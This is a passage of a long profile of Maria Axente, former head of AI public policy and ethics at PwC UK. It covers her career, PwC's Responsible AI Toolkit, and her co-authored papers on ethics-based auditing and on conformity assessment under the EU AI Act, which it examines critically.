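# Maria Axente, former head of AI public policy and ethics at PwC UK: career and work

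## Education and career, from Bucharest to PwC and her own firm

Maria Luciana Axente is a Romanian-born specialist in responsible AI who works in the United Kingdom. She became known at the professional services firm PwC UK, where her last post was Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics. She left PwC, probably in 2025, and now runs her own firm, Responsible Intelligence. Several profiles still list her under a PwC title.

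Responsible AI is the practice of building and using artificial intelligence under stated ethical principles, with specific people and procedures to make sure an organisation follows them. PwC UK audits companies' accounts and advises businesses and public bodies on tax, deals, technology and management. It belongs to an international network whose member firms are separate legal entities, according to PwC's website, so "PwC" in Axente's job titles means the British firm.

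Her public biography comes mostly from speakers' agencies, which have an interest in presenting her well, and from conference organisers, who tend to print whatever speakers send them. The longest account in her own words is an interview on the Data Democratization Podcast, *Responsible AI by design with Maria Axente, PwC UK*. She mentions that the Glasgow climate summit is under way, so the interview was recorded around the start of November 2021. When she describes her career, she names no employer before PwC and gives few dates. The agencies name earlier employers and give more dates, but don't say where the dates come from.

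### Business in Romania

Axente told the podcast's host, Alexandra Ebert, that she had studied computer science "very early". She probably meant at school, since she described a class where half the pupils were girls and many went into computing or engineering. She did not feel ready for a technical career and studied business and management instead. The agencies omit these first studies and begin with her jobs.

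Axente described Romania at the time as "just out of communism", with many openings and so few specialists that business owners hired young, inexperienced people to carry out their ideas. She recalled that a former boss used to buy a business and tell her to go and run it. In the same interview she said she had been working for close to twenty years, which places her first jobs in the early 2000s. "Just out" is a loose description, since the revolution took place in December 1989, but the shortage of experienced managers may well have lasted that long. In The Tech Humanist Show's *AI & Humanity* (2025), she began the story of her path into AI ethics with growing up under communism.

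Two speaker agencies name different businesses in their accounts of Axente's career. AI Speakers Agency, in *Maria Luciana Axente*, says she was managing director of the telecom retail division of Diverta, a Romanian retail chain. Champions Speakers does not mention Diverta. It says she began as an entrepreneur, founding and managing a luxury concept store in Bucharest while also serving as managing partner at Boom Media, where she helped clients with business and digital transformation (reorganising a company's work around digital technology).

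The two agencies' accounts don't conflict, but neither dates any of these jobs, so their order is unclear, and each job appears in only one account. The boss who bought businesses for her to run sounds more like an employer than a business partner, so that story may be about Diverta rather than a shop she founded herself, though this is a guess.

### An MBA and digital work in London

Axente came to the UK for an MBA. According to both agencies, she studied strategy, corporate governance and ethics at the University of Westminster. She explained in the interview with Ebert that she wanted a different kind of challenge and had decided to combine her business experience with technology.

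In 2021, when Ebert asked her about positive incentives for responsible AI, Axente recalled the ethics part of her degree. One difficulty in studying business ethics, she said, was showing that it paid. She asked how a company enters on its balance sheet a decision not to trade in certain countries or not to increase its carbon footprint. The same difficulty arises with incentives for responsible AI.

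No agency gives a year for Axente's MBA, but if two of their accounts are right, she had started it by 2011. According to AI Speakers Agency, she worked during her studies as a digital transformation consultant at John Bell & Croyden, a London pharmacy, and sat on an advisory board at the Association of MBAs, which accredits business schools' MBA courses. She then moved to Euromoney Institutional Investor, a financial publisher, as a digital consultant. Champions Speakers dates the Euromoney job to 2011 and her next one, as digital transformation lead at the IT services company Cognizant, to 2012.

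Neither Euromoney nor Cognizant kept her long, on these dates. Champions Speakers has her at PwC in 2014.

### From digital consultant to responsible AI lead

Axente's first PwC title, according to the Champions Speakers list, was consulting engagement manager for digital and AI strategy and policy. The AI part may be a later addition, because Axente told Ebert that she at first continued her earlier consulting work at PwC, mainly on digital and emerging technology, and that AI came in only when the firm set up a Center of Excellence for it. The center was a new team inside a larger unit that also dealt with blockchain, virtual and augmented reality, and drones. Its task was to work out what AI would mean, beyond the engineering, for the organisations PwC advised.

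She said that the team was founded, and that she joined it, "five years ago", meaning about 2016. Responsible AI was not yet a job there. By her account, she and her colleagues talked to the people then working on AI in Britain and gradually saw that clients would also need help with the consequences of using it. She took up that question, learning on the job, by studying and by talking to experts, and came to regard herself as a pioneer within the firm. She also said she had been lucky to be in the right place at the right time.

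Her titles in these years are less certain. Champions Speakers lists her as Responsible AI and AI for Good Lead from 2017. The Motivational Speakers Agency gives the same year in *Maria Luciana Axente*, but this is weak confirmation because the two agencies appear to work together. European Business Magazine credited an interview with her to The Motivational Speakers Agency at the top and to an interviewer from Champions Speakers at the bottom. Both agencies probably took the date from one shared file.

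A news item from the period conflicts with the agencies' date. On 2 December 2019, Romania Insider's *Romanian featured on list of European AI experts to follow on Twitter* (2019) described her as "artificial intelligence program driver and AI for Good Lead". It reported on a list of thirty people in European AI compiled by Sifted, a technology publication backed by the Financial Times. CogX's undated conference profile, *Maria Axente*, gives the same two titles and describes her work in almost the same words. Both texts must draw on one biography then in circulation, so they count as a single piece of evidence. That evidence is still better than the agencies' date, because it shows how she or PwC described her job at the time, whereas the agencies were looking back several years later.

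"Responsible AI" appears in her title later. The Carnegie Council, in *Maria Axente*, calls her responsible AI and AI for good lead on a page that features an event of April 2021, and Ebert used the same title when introducing her that November. Most likely she was already AI for Good lead in 2019, perhaps from 2017, and took the full title in 2020 or 2021. The agencies would then have backdated the full title to the year she began the work. An out-of-date biography could also explain the 2019 wording. Either way, the sources agree that she was working on the ethics of AI at PwC well before the end of 2019. AI Speakers Agency dates two credentials to the same period: a fellowship of the Royal Society of Arts in 2018 and an artificial intelligence programme at the University of Oxford in 2019. None of the three agencies that mention the Oxford programme calls it a degree.

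### What she meant by responsible AI

By 2021 the term had spread, and Axente complained to Ebert that businesses rarely define such words properly. Her team had first met the problem with "AI" itself. They decided which technologies PwC would count as AI, without trying to define the concept, so that they knew what skills to build, whom to hire and which products to include. She said clients needed the same thing. Many could not tell where advanced analytics stopped and AI began, so they did not know which of their people was responsible for what.

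Axente distinguished AI ethics from responsible AI. She described AI ethics as the field that works out "a vision of a good life with AI", which requires philosophers, sociologists and anthropologists. Responsible AI turns the parts of that vision that are clear enough to act on into rules, a governance structure and risk controls that apply throughout a system's development. When Ebert suggested that ethics was the more abstract of the two, Axente said she preferred to call it exploratory.

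Suppose a company wants software to rank job applicants. AI ethics covers the question of what would make the ranking fair. Responsible AI begins once the company has some answer, because someone then has to write that requirement into the design, test the software against it and take responsibility for the result.

The distinction suits a consultancy. Axente said it had let her team largely set aside the big debates about AI ethics and concentrate on what a client should do now. But somebody must still decide when a principle is clear enough to turn into a rule, and a firm that sells the rules has a reason to decide early. She did add that responsible AI includes changing power structures and habits of thought inside an organisation.

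### Head of AI Public Policy and Ethics

Champions Speakers dates her last PwC post from 2023. PwC's page, copyright 2024, confirms the title and her earlier role as Responsible AI lead, but gives no starting date for the later post. That post seems to have been new. AI Commons, in *Maria Axente*, calls it "newly established", and The Motivational Speakers Agency says she was the first to hold it. In this post, her work shifted towards public policy, including PwC's replies to government consultations.

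AI Speakers Agency still calls her by her old title, Responsible AI and AI for Good Lead, but also lists an honour she received in 2023, which suggests that it added the honour without updating the title.

Axente won the CogX prize for outstanding achievement in ethical AI, and LinkedIn named her a Top Voice in AI in 2023. She has also appeared on Computer Weekly's list of influential women in UK technology and on the TechWomen100 and 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics lists.

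### Leaving PwC

The sources include no public announcement of Axente's departure from PwC, so the date has to be inferred from how others described her. The latest evidence of her at the firm is *Maria Axente*, an undated page from the IAPP, a professional association for people who work on privacy. It lists her under her PwC title as a speaker at the association's 2025 UK data protection conference. The page copies PwC's own biography of her almost word for word, and conference organisers often collect such texts months ahead. She was probably still at the firm when the organisers drew up their programme.

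The clearest sign that she had left PwC comes from the same year. *Maria Luciana Axente*, the UK Open Multimodal AI Network's biography of her as a keynote speaker at the MultimodalAI'25 conference, introduces her as the founder and chief executive of her own firm, Responsible Intelligence, and describes her PwC post as a past role. It was online by December 2025. The notes for the Tech Humanist Show's episode of 24 July 2025 are less clear. They describe her as a prominent voice in AI ethics "at PwC UK" and do not mention a new firm. She may still have been there in the summer, but the producers may equally have been summing up the career she had just described to them, or have recorded the conversation some time before.

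Company data may slightly narrow down the date she left PwC. CorpSignals' *Responsible Intelligence Ltd*, a commercial listing of company data, shows a private limited company of that name, registered in England and Wales on 11 March 2025, with one director and one owner. Its declared business is IT consultancy, software development and management consultancy. The company is probably hers, but the only evidence is that the name, timing and line of work match. It changed its name after registration, so it must have started under a different one. She could plausibly have been preparing to leave in March 2025, but people also register companies before they resign or for work on the side, so the registration is a poor guide to when she left. She most likely left during 2025 and had gone by December. If the company is hers, the first half of the year is more likely than the second.

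According to the UK Open Multimodal AI Network, she founded Responsible Intelligence to take her expertise directly to the leaders who are shaping AI systems. In an interview published by European Business Magazine, she said she often runs workshops in which staff work through realistic dilemmas from procurement, marketing or operations and discuss what responsibility would look like in each case. She said her firm helps companies build this kind of culture. The magazine's introduction still calls her Responsible AI and AI for Good Lead at PwC, although she had moved on to at least one other job by then.

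Champions Speakers now describes Axente as PwC's former head of public policy and ethics, but its dated list of her posts stops in 2024 and omits Responsible Intelligence. The company in the CorpSignals listing was still active in 2026 and made its yearly confirmation statement, in which a company confirms its registered details, on 10 March.

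## Her work at PwC UK and her advice to companies

At PwC, Axente moved from helping to build an AI team to speaking for the firm on AI policy. CogX says she played "a crucial part" in setting up the Center of Excellence and in the firm's AI strategy. AI Speakers Agency says she was responsible for that strategy, which seems odd given her title at the time, AI programme driver. Axente said on the Data Democratization Podcast that the team began with a governance framework for AI. The framework ran from a client's corporate strategy through to round-the-clock monitoring of the system after launch.

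As Responsible AI lead, she managed PwC's use of responsible AI and data across its UK business, operations and clients, according to *Maria Luciana Axente* by Jesus College, Cambridge, where she is a research associate. Byford and Axente (2020), in *Responsible AI with Maria Axente*, add that she advised partners in universities and government. Neither source gives a budget, staff numbers or client names, so the size of the job is hard to judge.

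In the policy post, Axente was responsible for bringing ethical and policy considerations into PwC's AI strategies, building partnerships and leading the firm's part in public debates. AI Commons adds that she aligned those strategies with trends in regulation. By then Chris Oxborough was running the practice. PwC UK's page about the toolkit names him as lead for responsible AI and lists Axente, under her new title, as one of four contacts.

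### Replies to public consultations

AI Commons says Axente led PwC's responses to public consultations. Two published responses show what PwC told governments, but there is no good reason to credit her with either.

In June 2020 PwC International responded to the European Commission's White Paper on AI, an early step towards the EU AI Act. PwC asked for clearer definitions of AI and its risks. It recommended borrowing risk tiering from financial services, where firms sort their models by potential harm to consumers, financial importance and regulatory risk. It thought voluntary labels could be useful for lower-risk systems but warned that they might give consumers a false sense of safety. It also wanted incentives for companies to assess risks in the whole process around a model, not only in the model itself.

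Michael Stewart, PwC's global leader for corporate affairs, signed the letter. It listed Anand Rao, the network's global AI leader, as the contact, and Jacomien van den Hurk filed the form. Axente's name does not appear, and the reply came about three years before her policy post. Parts of the reply sound like her, such as its emphasis on turning principles into action and its suggestion that schoolchildren explore AI and ethics. She may have contributed, but her colleagues used much the same language.

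The other reply, *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, came from PwC's Australian firm, not the British one, and went to the Australian government's 2023 consultation. It argued that rules should take account of how people apply an AI system as well as how it works. No known reply from Axente's time as head of policy bears her name, so the claim that she led this work is based on profiles.

### What is in the Responsible AI Toolkit

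The Responsible AI Toolkit is PwC's set of frameworks, questionnaires and software for putting responsible AI into practice. PwC launched it in July 2019. The firm's fullest public description is in PwC's *A practical guide to Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, from the same year, which divides the subject into five dimensions:

- **Governance** supports all the others. A client should know who is accountable for a system, what controls track its performance and whether its results are reproducible.
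- **Ethics and regulation** covers compliance with the law and the work of turning general principles into guidance that front-line staff can follow.
- **Interpretability and explainability** means giving reasons for a decision in a form that suits the listener, who may be a regulator, a data scientist or a customer.
- **Robustness and security** concerns faults and attacks. PwC's example is a doctored stop sign that a self-driving car reads as a 30 mph speed limit.
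- **Bias and fairness** starts from PwC's concession that no decision is fair to everyone. The client has to choose a definition of fairness and state it clearly.

*Implementing the OECD AI Principles* (Evgeniou and Boza, 2022) divides the toolkit differently, into three modules. Evgeniou and Boza wrote it for Business at OECD, which represents companies at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The strategy module compares a client's approach to issues such as transparency with existing policies and regulations. The performance and security module contains six technical tools. The third module covers risk, compliance and governance, and uses the "three lines of defence" model from finance, with separate duties for data scientists, compliance staff and internal auditors.

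PwC doesn't publish a list of what a client must supply, but the descriptions imply most of it. Staff answer diagnostic questions about how the company works now, and data scientists provide the model and its data. The client gets a description of the gaps in its procedures, a rating of its risks with actions to reduce them, and rules for who decides what at each stage, from the first business decision to retraining the model.

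The Bias and Fairness analyser tests a model against more than thirty definitions of fairness and gives a score for each. The definitions can conflict. Suppose 100 younger and 100 older people apply for loans, and 60 of the younger and 80 of the older would repay. A perfect model would approve exactly those 140 people. It would treat all reliable borrowers alike, which is one kind of fairness, but it would fail a test that requires equal approval rates for both age groups. The software can measure the difference, but the lender has to decide which test matters. Evgeniou and Boza also use lending as their example, and note that a fairer model will probably affect the lender's costs and revenues.

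Neither description lists the thirty-odd definitions, explains how PwC calculates the scores or specifies how low a score should be before a client stops using a model. They also give no prices, client numbers or examples of a client changing or dropping a system because of the results. The toolkit is not open source. According to Evgeniou and Boza, PwC's reason is that clients without guidance might use it to tick boxes or approve models without a proper process. That worry is reasonable, but keeping the toolkit closed means independent researchers cannot easily check the tools and clients need PwC's help to use them.

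Axente was fairly open about the toolkit's weak points. In late 2021 she told Ebert that it had close to thirty components, which clients could choose from like Lego bricks. The modules for testing a model's fairness, explainability and the like had "not been as successful" as the rest. She explained that testing is a form of audit, and most companies had not yet settled the roles and processes that an audit would examine. Other components helped them do that, choose ethical principles, or buy AI from suppliers. She seems to have meant that few clients took up the tests, not that the tests gave wrong results.

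### Who made it, and does it work?

Descriptions of Axente's part in the toolkit vary by source. AI Speakers Agency calls her "the mastermind behind" it, and The Motivational Speakers Agency says she "pioneered the development" of it. CogX says only that she played a crucial part, and Byford and Axente say the same in almost identical words on their podcast page.

PwC's profile of Axente does not mention the toolkit. The firm's 2019 guide lists Rao and two colleagues in Australia and China as contacts, but not Axente. Evgeniou and Boza put the team at around forty people of seventeen nationalities, and Axente told Ebert that "a global team" had put the toolkit together. Most likely, she was one of many contributors, though an important one and perhaps the leading one in Britain.

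No independent study appears to have tested whether companies that use the toolkit end up with fairer or safer systems. Evgeniou and Boza come closest to an outside view, but they relied on interviews with the companies concerned and collected good practice rather than measuring results. ITnation's *Responsible AI in 2026* reports that 58% of respondents to PwC's 2025 survey said responsible AI initiatives improved returns and efficiency. Those are opinions about responsible AI in general, so they don't show whether the toolkit works. A proper test would compare a client's systems before and after it used the toolkit, ideally alongside those of a similar company that did not use it.

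### Teams, values and people

Axente's advice to companies was mostly about people. "AI ethics is a team sport," she said in Fiddler AI's *Responsible AI Podcast Ep.1*. The episode page has no date, but it was probably 2021, because Ebert recalled a comparison Axente had made in an interview earlier that year. She had likened data scientists to doctors because the numbers on their screens represent people's lives. On the podcast, she added that doctors have a system of support and that companies should build a similar one for data scientists.

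She also saw why this was unlikely to happen by itself. Executives want to know why they should pay for the extra work, while data scientists mainly want to make their models more accurate. Change therefore had to come from the top and the bottom of the company at once. She suggested rewarding the staff involved with bonuses, time off, charity work or a trip to Disneyland, for example.

In Sama's *PwC UK's AI for Good Lead Maria Luciana Axente* (2022), Axente said that values depend on context and that each organisation, whether it builds or uses AI, will have its own. One difficulty is that a company could choose values that suit it. Her framework limits this freedom by putting compliance with the law next to ethics, and Sama's episode notes also mention "universal ethics". It is less clear how a company would discover that its own values fall short.

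She told the same programme that AI has a human problem and not a technical one. Her reason, she told Ebert, was that data reflects the society it comes from, including its inequalities, and an algorithm can then repeat those inequalities on a large scale. Her claim goes too far, because the doctored stop sign in PwC's own guide is a technical problem. But she is right about the lender, because better engineering would not determine which definition of fairness it should choose.

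### An example: buying recruitment software

Axente told Ebert that much of the AI companies use comes from suppliers, and that buyers are "absolutely unprepared" to examine it. She gave recruitment systems as an example. Companies can apply her advice from the two podcasts step by step when buying such a system.

The company should first ask whether to use the software at all. Axente wanted the industry to move from "can we build it" to "should we build it", and a buyer can ask a similar question. The next step is an impact assessment, a questionnaire about who the system will affect, how, and what could limit the harm. The company might ask which applicants the software could wrongly reject, and what tests the supplier has run. It can model this on the data protection assessments that EU law already requires for some uses of personal data. Axente thought impact assessments were more practical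 than ethical frameworks, which she called "fuzzy", but she also told Fiddler AI that companies did not need giant questionnaires. A short questionnaire is easier to finish but may miss something important.

Someone must then be responsible for the risk, and Axente advised companies to adapt their existing committees and give members the knowledge to judge AI, rather than set up new structures. The staff who buy and use the software also need training. Once the software is running, the company has to keep monitoring it. She expected this to be the expensive part, especially for firms outside financial services, which have less practice in managing risk. Work on ethics at the design stage costs little by comparison, and she called it the best way to reduce risk because most of the risks of AI, such as bias and opacity, are ethical.

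The weak point is that the buyer depends on the supplier. A careful questionnaire won't help much if the supplier cannot or will not answer it. PwC had noted in its 2020 reply to the Commission that companies may not have enough insight into the models they buy.

Axente told Fiddler AI that responsible AI could give a company an advantage over competitors, but that it was too early for hard data and believing it was "a bit of a leap of faith". She told Ebert that any advantage would be temporary, because she hoped responsible AI would become normal. She recommended Microsoft and IBM as examples, but warned that both are technology companies and that others would have to start from different structures.

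### Principles and practice in 2025

In the Fiddler AI interview, Axente said she hoped that within five years responsible AI would be the only way of doing AI, given visionary leaders, regulation and pressure from society. While head of policy, she also discussed voluntary commitments and lessons from other industries, according to Regulating AI's *AI Development and Cultural Values with Maria Luciana Axente*.

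In July 2025 Axente was still discussing the gap between principles and practice. According to the notes for her episode of The Tech Humanist Show, she talked about the trouble companies have in introducing AI both ethically and practically, and about the need to train everyone, including users. The notes also include the question of whether the rush for dominance in AI is overshadowing humanity and ethics, and the episode had chapters on AI nationalism and global cooperation. The producers wrote these descriptions, so they are a better guide to her topics than to her exact arguments.

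She explained the gap in the undated interview with European Business Magazine. Expertise on responsible AI is openly available, she said, but a company's policies "could end up being buried in a handbook". Training helps, but employees also need to feel safe questioning an AI system and to be free not to use it. In 2021 she had mainly wanted staff to ask questions. Letting them refuse to use AI is a bigger demand, and a company that has rebuilt its work around AI may be reluctant to agree to it.

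### PwC's commercial interest

The main objection to Axente's work at PwC is that the firm makes money from the concern she encouraged. PwC ends its 2019 guide with the words "PwC can help". In *Responsible AI*, PwC's Irish firm offers insurers the toolkit as a way to prepare for regulation, so new laws can bring in new clients. PwC also suggested to the European Commission that companies could voluntarily hire accredited independent parties for assurance, an outside check against a recognised standard. Firms like PwC sell assurance. If one firm designed a client's controls and later gave assurance on them, it would be checking its own work.

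Advice can be sound even when the adviser profits from it, and much of Axente's advice was not very good for PwC's business. She told companies to start with a list of questions, use the committees they already had and keep things simple, most of which they could do without PwC. She admitted in public that some of the toolkit's modules had done poorly and that the business case lacked hard data. The harms she warned about were also real. She often cited Amazon's recruitment tool, which the company scrapped after it showed bias against women.

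This is a good defence of Axente's advice but a weaker one of the toolkit. Buyers still have to rely on PwC's own claims about what the toolkit achieves, and the firm could change that by publishing its tests and some anonymised results. Axente has left PwC, but the objection also applies to her new firm, Responsible Intelligence, because it too sells advice on responsible AI.

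## The papers on auditing AI with Jakob Mökander and Luciano Floridi

In 2021 Axente co-wrote two academic papers on auditing AI. She wrote the first with Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at the same institute, and Federico Casolari, a lawyer at the University of Bologna, joined them for the second.

Both papers are conceptual. Axente and her co-authors argue from earlier research and the text of a draft law, and they do not test an audit. They start from a problem similar to the one Axente described to Ebert, the lack of settled roles and processes.

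### Ethics-based auditing

In *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, published in AI & Society in 2021, Mökander and Axente use the term "automated decision-making systems" (ADMS) rather than "AI systems". They mean software that makes judgements affecting people with little or no human intervention, and they add that the choice of term doesn't matter.

Ethics-based auditing is a structured process that checks whether an organisation or system has behaved consistently with stated ethical principles, beyond what the law requires. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) had already defined it that July in an article with the same main title, written without Axente. The paper with Axente is about how a company could put such auditing into practice.

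Suppose a small company sells a tool that reads CVs, scores each applicant and passes the top fifth to a recruiter. The company has promised that the tool will not mark people down for career breaks, even though the law may allow it. An ethics-based audit would look for evidence that the company keeps this promise, which a published code of conduct does not provide.

Mökander and Axente call this kind of audit "soft" because no law requires it, and "formal" because the organisation officially adopts, announces and enforces it, as it would a budget or a bonus scheme. Shared habits and beliefs also affect how staff behave, but they are informal and would be hard to audit.

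Mökander and Axente treat software as one part of a larger system that includes the people and organisations around it. Citing the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, they argue that most serious failures come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. The CV tool might do exactly what its developers asked and find people who resemble past hires. If few past hires had taken a career break, the tool would violate the company's promise without any bug in the code. An auditor who read only the code could easily miss this.

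### Eleven places to intervene

An intervention point is a moment or structure in an organisation where a decision can change how an AI system behaves. Mökander and Axente list eleven and say the list is incomplete. Many already exist in most companies, so an audit should connect and check them before anyone adds a new layer of management.

One of the eleven concerns the company's statement of values, and another its principles and codes of conduct. The auditor asks whether the company has published them and whether they give staff practical guidance. For example, "A career break must not lower the score" would help a developer much more than "We treat applicants fairly."

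Five concern people and structures: ethics boards, consultation with those affected, staff training, performance incentives and channels for reporting problems. Incentives may be the most revealing. If the CV company pays its developers a bonus for matching recruiters' past choices, the bonus rewards them for repeating the pattern the company has promised to avoid.

The next two cover the development of the product itself, then its deployment and redesign. Here the auditor asks which trade-offs the developers made and why, and whether they piloted the product before launch.

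The last items on the list are periodic audits and continuous monitoring of the system's outputs. Monitoring needs a limit, set in advance, at which somebody has to act. Suppose 1,000 people apply, 200 of whom have had a career break, and the tool shortlists 200 applicants. If career breaks made no difference and the two groups were equally qualified, about 40 people on the shortlist would have had one. The company might decide to investigate if that number falls to 30 or below. If it were only 16, staff would have to find out whether the cause was the data, the design or the way recruiters used the scores.

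Management remains responsible for acting on all this. The auditor makes sure that staff have asked the right questions, verifies the company's claims and checks that there are enough records to answer an inquiry from a regulator or a rejected applicant. Mökander and Axente want the auditor to be independent of the normal chain of command, even when the auditor is a department of the same company, but also to work closely with the people under audit. These aims are in tension, and the paper does not explain how to achieve both.

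### What governments could do, and how audits could fail

The paper ends with eight recommendations to governments and regulators. The most important is for an independent body to oversee the auditors. It would authorise organisations to audit tools such as the CV tool and inspect how those organisations work, but would not normally approve the tools itself. For this role, Mökander and Axente suggest using the institutions planned for the EU AI Act, or widening the powers of existing regulators in each industry.

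They also ask governments to provide working definitions of ADMS, standard measures and report formats, places to share good practice, and guidance on conflicts between values such as accuracy and privacy. Governments could reward companies that volunteer for audits, for instance with tax breaks, and could audit their own systems first. Companies that publish misleading information could face fines even though the audits are voluntary. The paper compares this with food labelling, where sellers don't have to offer vegetarian food but may not label meat as vegetarian.

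Mökander and Axente are frank about how companies could abuse the process. They take three of the risks from Floridi's earlier work:

- Ethics shopping means picking principles that justify what the company already does. The CV company might promise fairness over career breaks because its tool happens to do well on that point, and avoid the subject of age.
- Ethics bluewashing means making ethical claims without evidence, such as advertising an "audited" tool when the auditor saw only policy documents.
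- Ethics lobbying means using self-regulation to delay or avoid laws.

Mökander and Axente respond to the first two by arguing that a company will find it harder to cheat if it has to state its principles openly and publish an independent auditor's results. This is sensible, but in a voluntary scheme the company also decides whether to publish. They concede that auditing helps organisations that "genuinely seek to adhere" to ethical guidelines, and those are probably not the ones that most need an audit. On lobbying, Mökander and Axente say only that auditing should not be an excuse to delay necessary laws.

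They add that an audit could focus on one value at the expense of others, follow the priorities of an interest group, or hold software to a higher standard than the people it replaces. The last risk matters for the CV tool, because a recruiter reading 1,000 CVs by hand may also be biased against career breaks.

### Audits in the draft AI Act

A law can require audits of companies that would never volunteer for them. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act on 21 April 2021. In *Conformity Assessments and Post-market Monitoring*, published in Minds and Machines that November, Mökander, Axente and colleagues interpret the draft as a plan for a Europe-wide system of AI auditing under other names.

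The draft banned a few uses of AI, left most alone and placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems. Recruitment software was on the high-risk list, so the company selling the CV tool would need a conformity assessment, a check that the tool meets the law's requirements, before putting it on the market. Mökander and colleagues describe three ways to do this assessment.

AI used as a safety component in a product such as a medical device or a toy goes through the outside check that the product already needs. For stand-alone software like the CV tool, the provider may be able to do the assessment itself, which is called internal control in the draft. Otherwise a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, examines the provider's technical documents and quality management system.

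Mökander and colleagues found the draft circular on which route applies to the CV tool. As they understood it, a provider could use internal control only if its system fully complied with the requirements, but the assessment was supposed to establish whether it did. The draft was clearer than they suggest, because Article 43 assigned every system on the stand-alone list except biometric systems to internal control. The adopted Act does the same.

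So the CV company checks its own work, and no outsider has to examine the tool first. The company documents what the tool is for, how it built the tool and why it made its main design choices, including training on past hires. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and enters the tool in an EU database. The Commission reasoned that providers are best placed to fix problems early and that few outsiders yet knew how to audit AI. Internal auditors can also see more of a company's work than outside auditors, though they have more reason to overlook its faults.

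After the sale, post-market monitoring requires the provider to record and analyse how a high-risk system performs in use, report serious incidents, and correct or withdraw a system that breaks the rules. The CV company must therefore get information from employers, who may control the tool's logs. Mökander and colleagues point out that this monitoring covers a system's effects, whereas the conformity assessment mostly covers its purpose and code. The career-break problem might show up only in the effects.

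Fines were meant to make providers take this seriously. Both the preprint and the journal version give the top fine as 30,000 euros or 6% of turnover, whichever is higher, alongside a fine of up to 10 million euros for the lesser offence of misleading the authorities. The 30,000 is a misprint for 30 million, the figure in the draft law. The adopted Act raised the top fine to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover.

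### The seven gaps, five years later

Mökander and colleagues supported the draft overall but listed seven gaps. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 closed some of them at least partly.

| Gap | Example from the paper | The adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract requirements | Training data had to be "free of errors" | Data must be free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
| Unclear scope | The definition of AI included common statistical methods, while the high-risk list left out insurance premiums | The definition depends on a system's ability to infer, and the list includes pricing for life and health insurance |
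| Vague terms | A ban on "subliminal techniques" might cover everyday nudging | The ban has new wording, and the Commission has published guidelines with examples |
| Missing procedures | The draft set no minimum time for keeping logs and no interval for notified bodies' audits | Providers keep logs for at least six months, but there is still no fixed interval for audits |
| Weak institutions | The Commission chaired the new European AI Board | A member state's representative chairs it |
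| Conflicting values | Providers had no guidance on which definition of fairness to prefer | Providers still have to choose |
| Few outside checks | Most providers of high-risk systems assessed themselves | Recruitment software still goes through internal control |

There is no evidence that the paper caused any of these changes. The EU's data protection authorities had made several of the same complaints in June 2021, and Mökander and colleagues cite them.

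The paper emphasises vague criteria and internal checks most. The rewording of the "free of errors" requirement addresses the most obvious example of a vague criterion, since no large collection of CVs is free of errors. But the new wording requires a best effort without specifying how good the result has to be. The CV company still needs to know how many mislabelled CVs are too many, and whether its data represents people with career breaks well enough. Harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules that providers can follow to show they comply, are meant to settle these questions.

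The standards bodies missed deadlines for those standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July and better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amends the Act, citing the missing standards and slow preparations in the member states. Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026 and will now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products will start on 2 August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, so the CV company has sixteen more months to comply.

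Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has mainly gained time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, while Mökander and colleagues worried more about unclear demands and weak checks. Both could be right, because an unclear rule is expensive for a careful company, which has to guess what will satisfy it, but easy for a careless one.

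The rules on internal checks have changed little. Mökander and colleagues proposed requiring providers to publish their assessments, including design trade-offs, or letting independent auditors inspect providers' quality systems without a fixed schedule. They noted that a company may cheat even when outsiders do the testing, as Volkswagen did by installing software to manipulate exhaust gases during emissions tests. The 2026 amendments make some internal duties lighter. All small and medium-sized companies, not only the very smallest, may now use a simplified quality management system. Employers and providers must now support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure it. Staff training is one of the eleven intervention points, so voluntary audits now have slightly more to cover.

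### Do AI audits work?

Neither paper offers good evidence that audits improve AI systems. Mökander and Axente write that standard forms of evaluation have been shown to make systems follow ethical principles more closely, but their source is *A Mulching Proposal* (2019) by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, a satire in which an imaginary algorithm selects elderly people to be turned into slurry. Keyes, Hutson and Durbin audit the system until it is fair, accountable and transparent, and it still kills people. Their point is that a dreadful system can pass an ethics audit, so the satire counts against the claim it is cited for.

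Mökander and Floridi provided better evidence the following year in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022). They spent twelve months observing the drug company AstraZeneca as it prepared for and went through an ethics-based audit. The main difficulties were familiar management problems, such as applying the same standards across a decentralised company, deciding what the audit should cover and measuring its results. This supports the argument that audits have to fit into the way a company already runs, and shows that a large company can complete one. It doesn't show that AstraZeneca's AI became fairer or safer. AstraZeneca was also paying for Mökander's doctorate, and a single company that agreed to let researchers in is unlikely to be typical.

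*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of ways to address bias in medical AI, found no formal requirements for how often to audit a system and no agreed guidance on who should be on the audit team.

Researchers could test ethics-based auditing directly and fairly simply by building several CV-screening tools with known faults, including one that penalises career breaks, and counting how many faults different auditors found. Until someone runs a test like this, the case for ethics-based auditing depends mostly on the idea being reasonable and on the long use of audits in finance.

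### Affiliations and declared interests

Both papers list Axente as a member of the advisory board of the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI, a group of UK parliamentarians. Neither lists her affiliation with PwC, where she worked at the time. The AI & Society paper names PwC and Deloitte as professional services firms developing frameworks for auditing AI, and cites PwC's 2019 guide.

In their declarations for the Minds and Machines article, the authors report no conflict of interest and disclose that AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctorate. They name Mökander as the main author and state that Axente, Casolari and Floridi contributed equally.

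## Advisory posts in Parliament, industry, children's rights and defence

Axente advised many bodies while at PwC, including the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI (APPG AI), which she named as her affiliation in the auditing papers. None of these posts let her make law or government policy, and the only evidence for several of them is a line in a profile.

### The parliamentary group on AI

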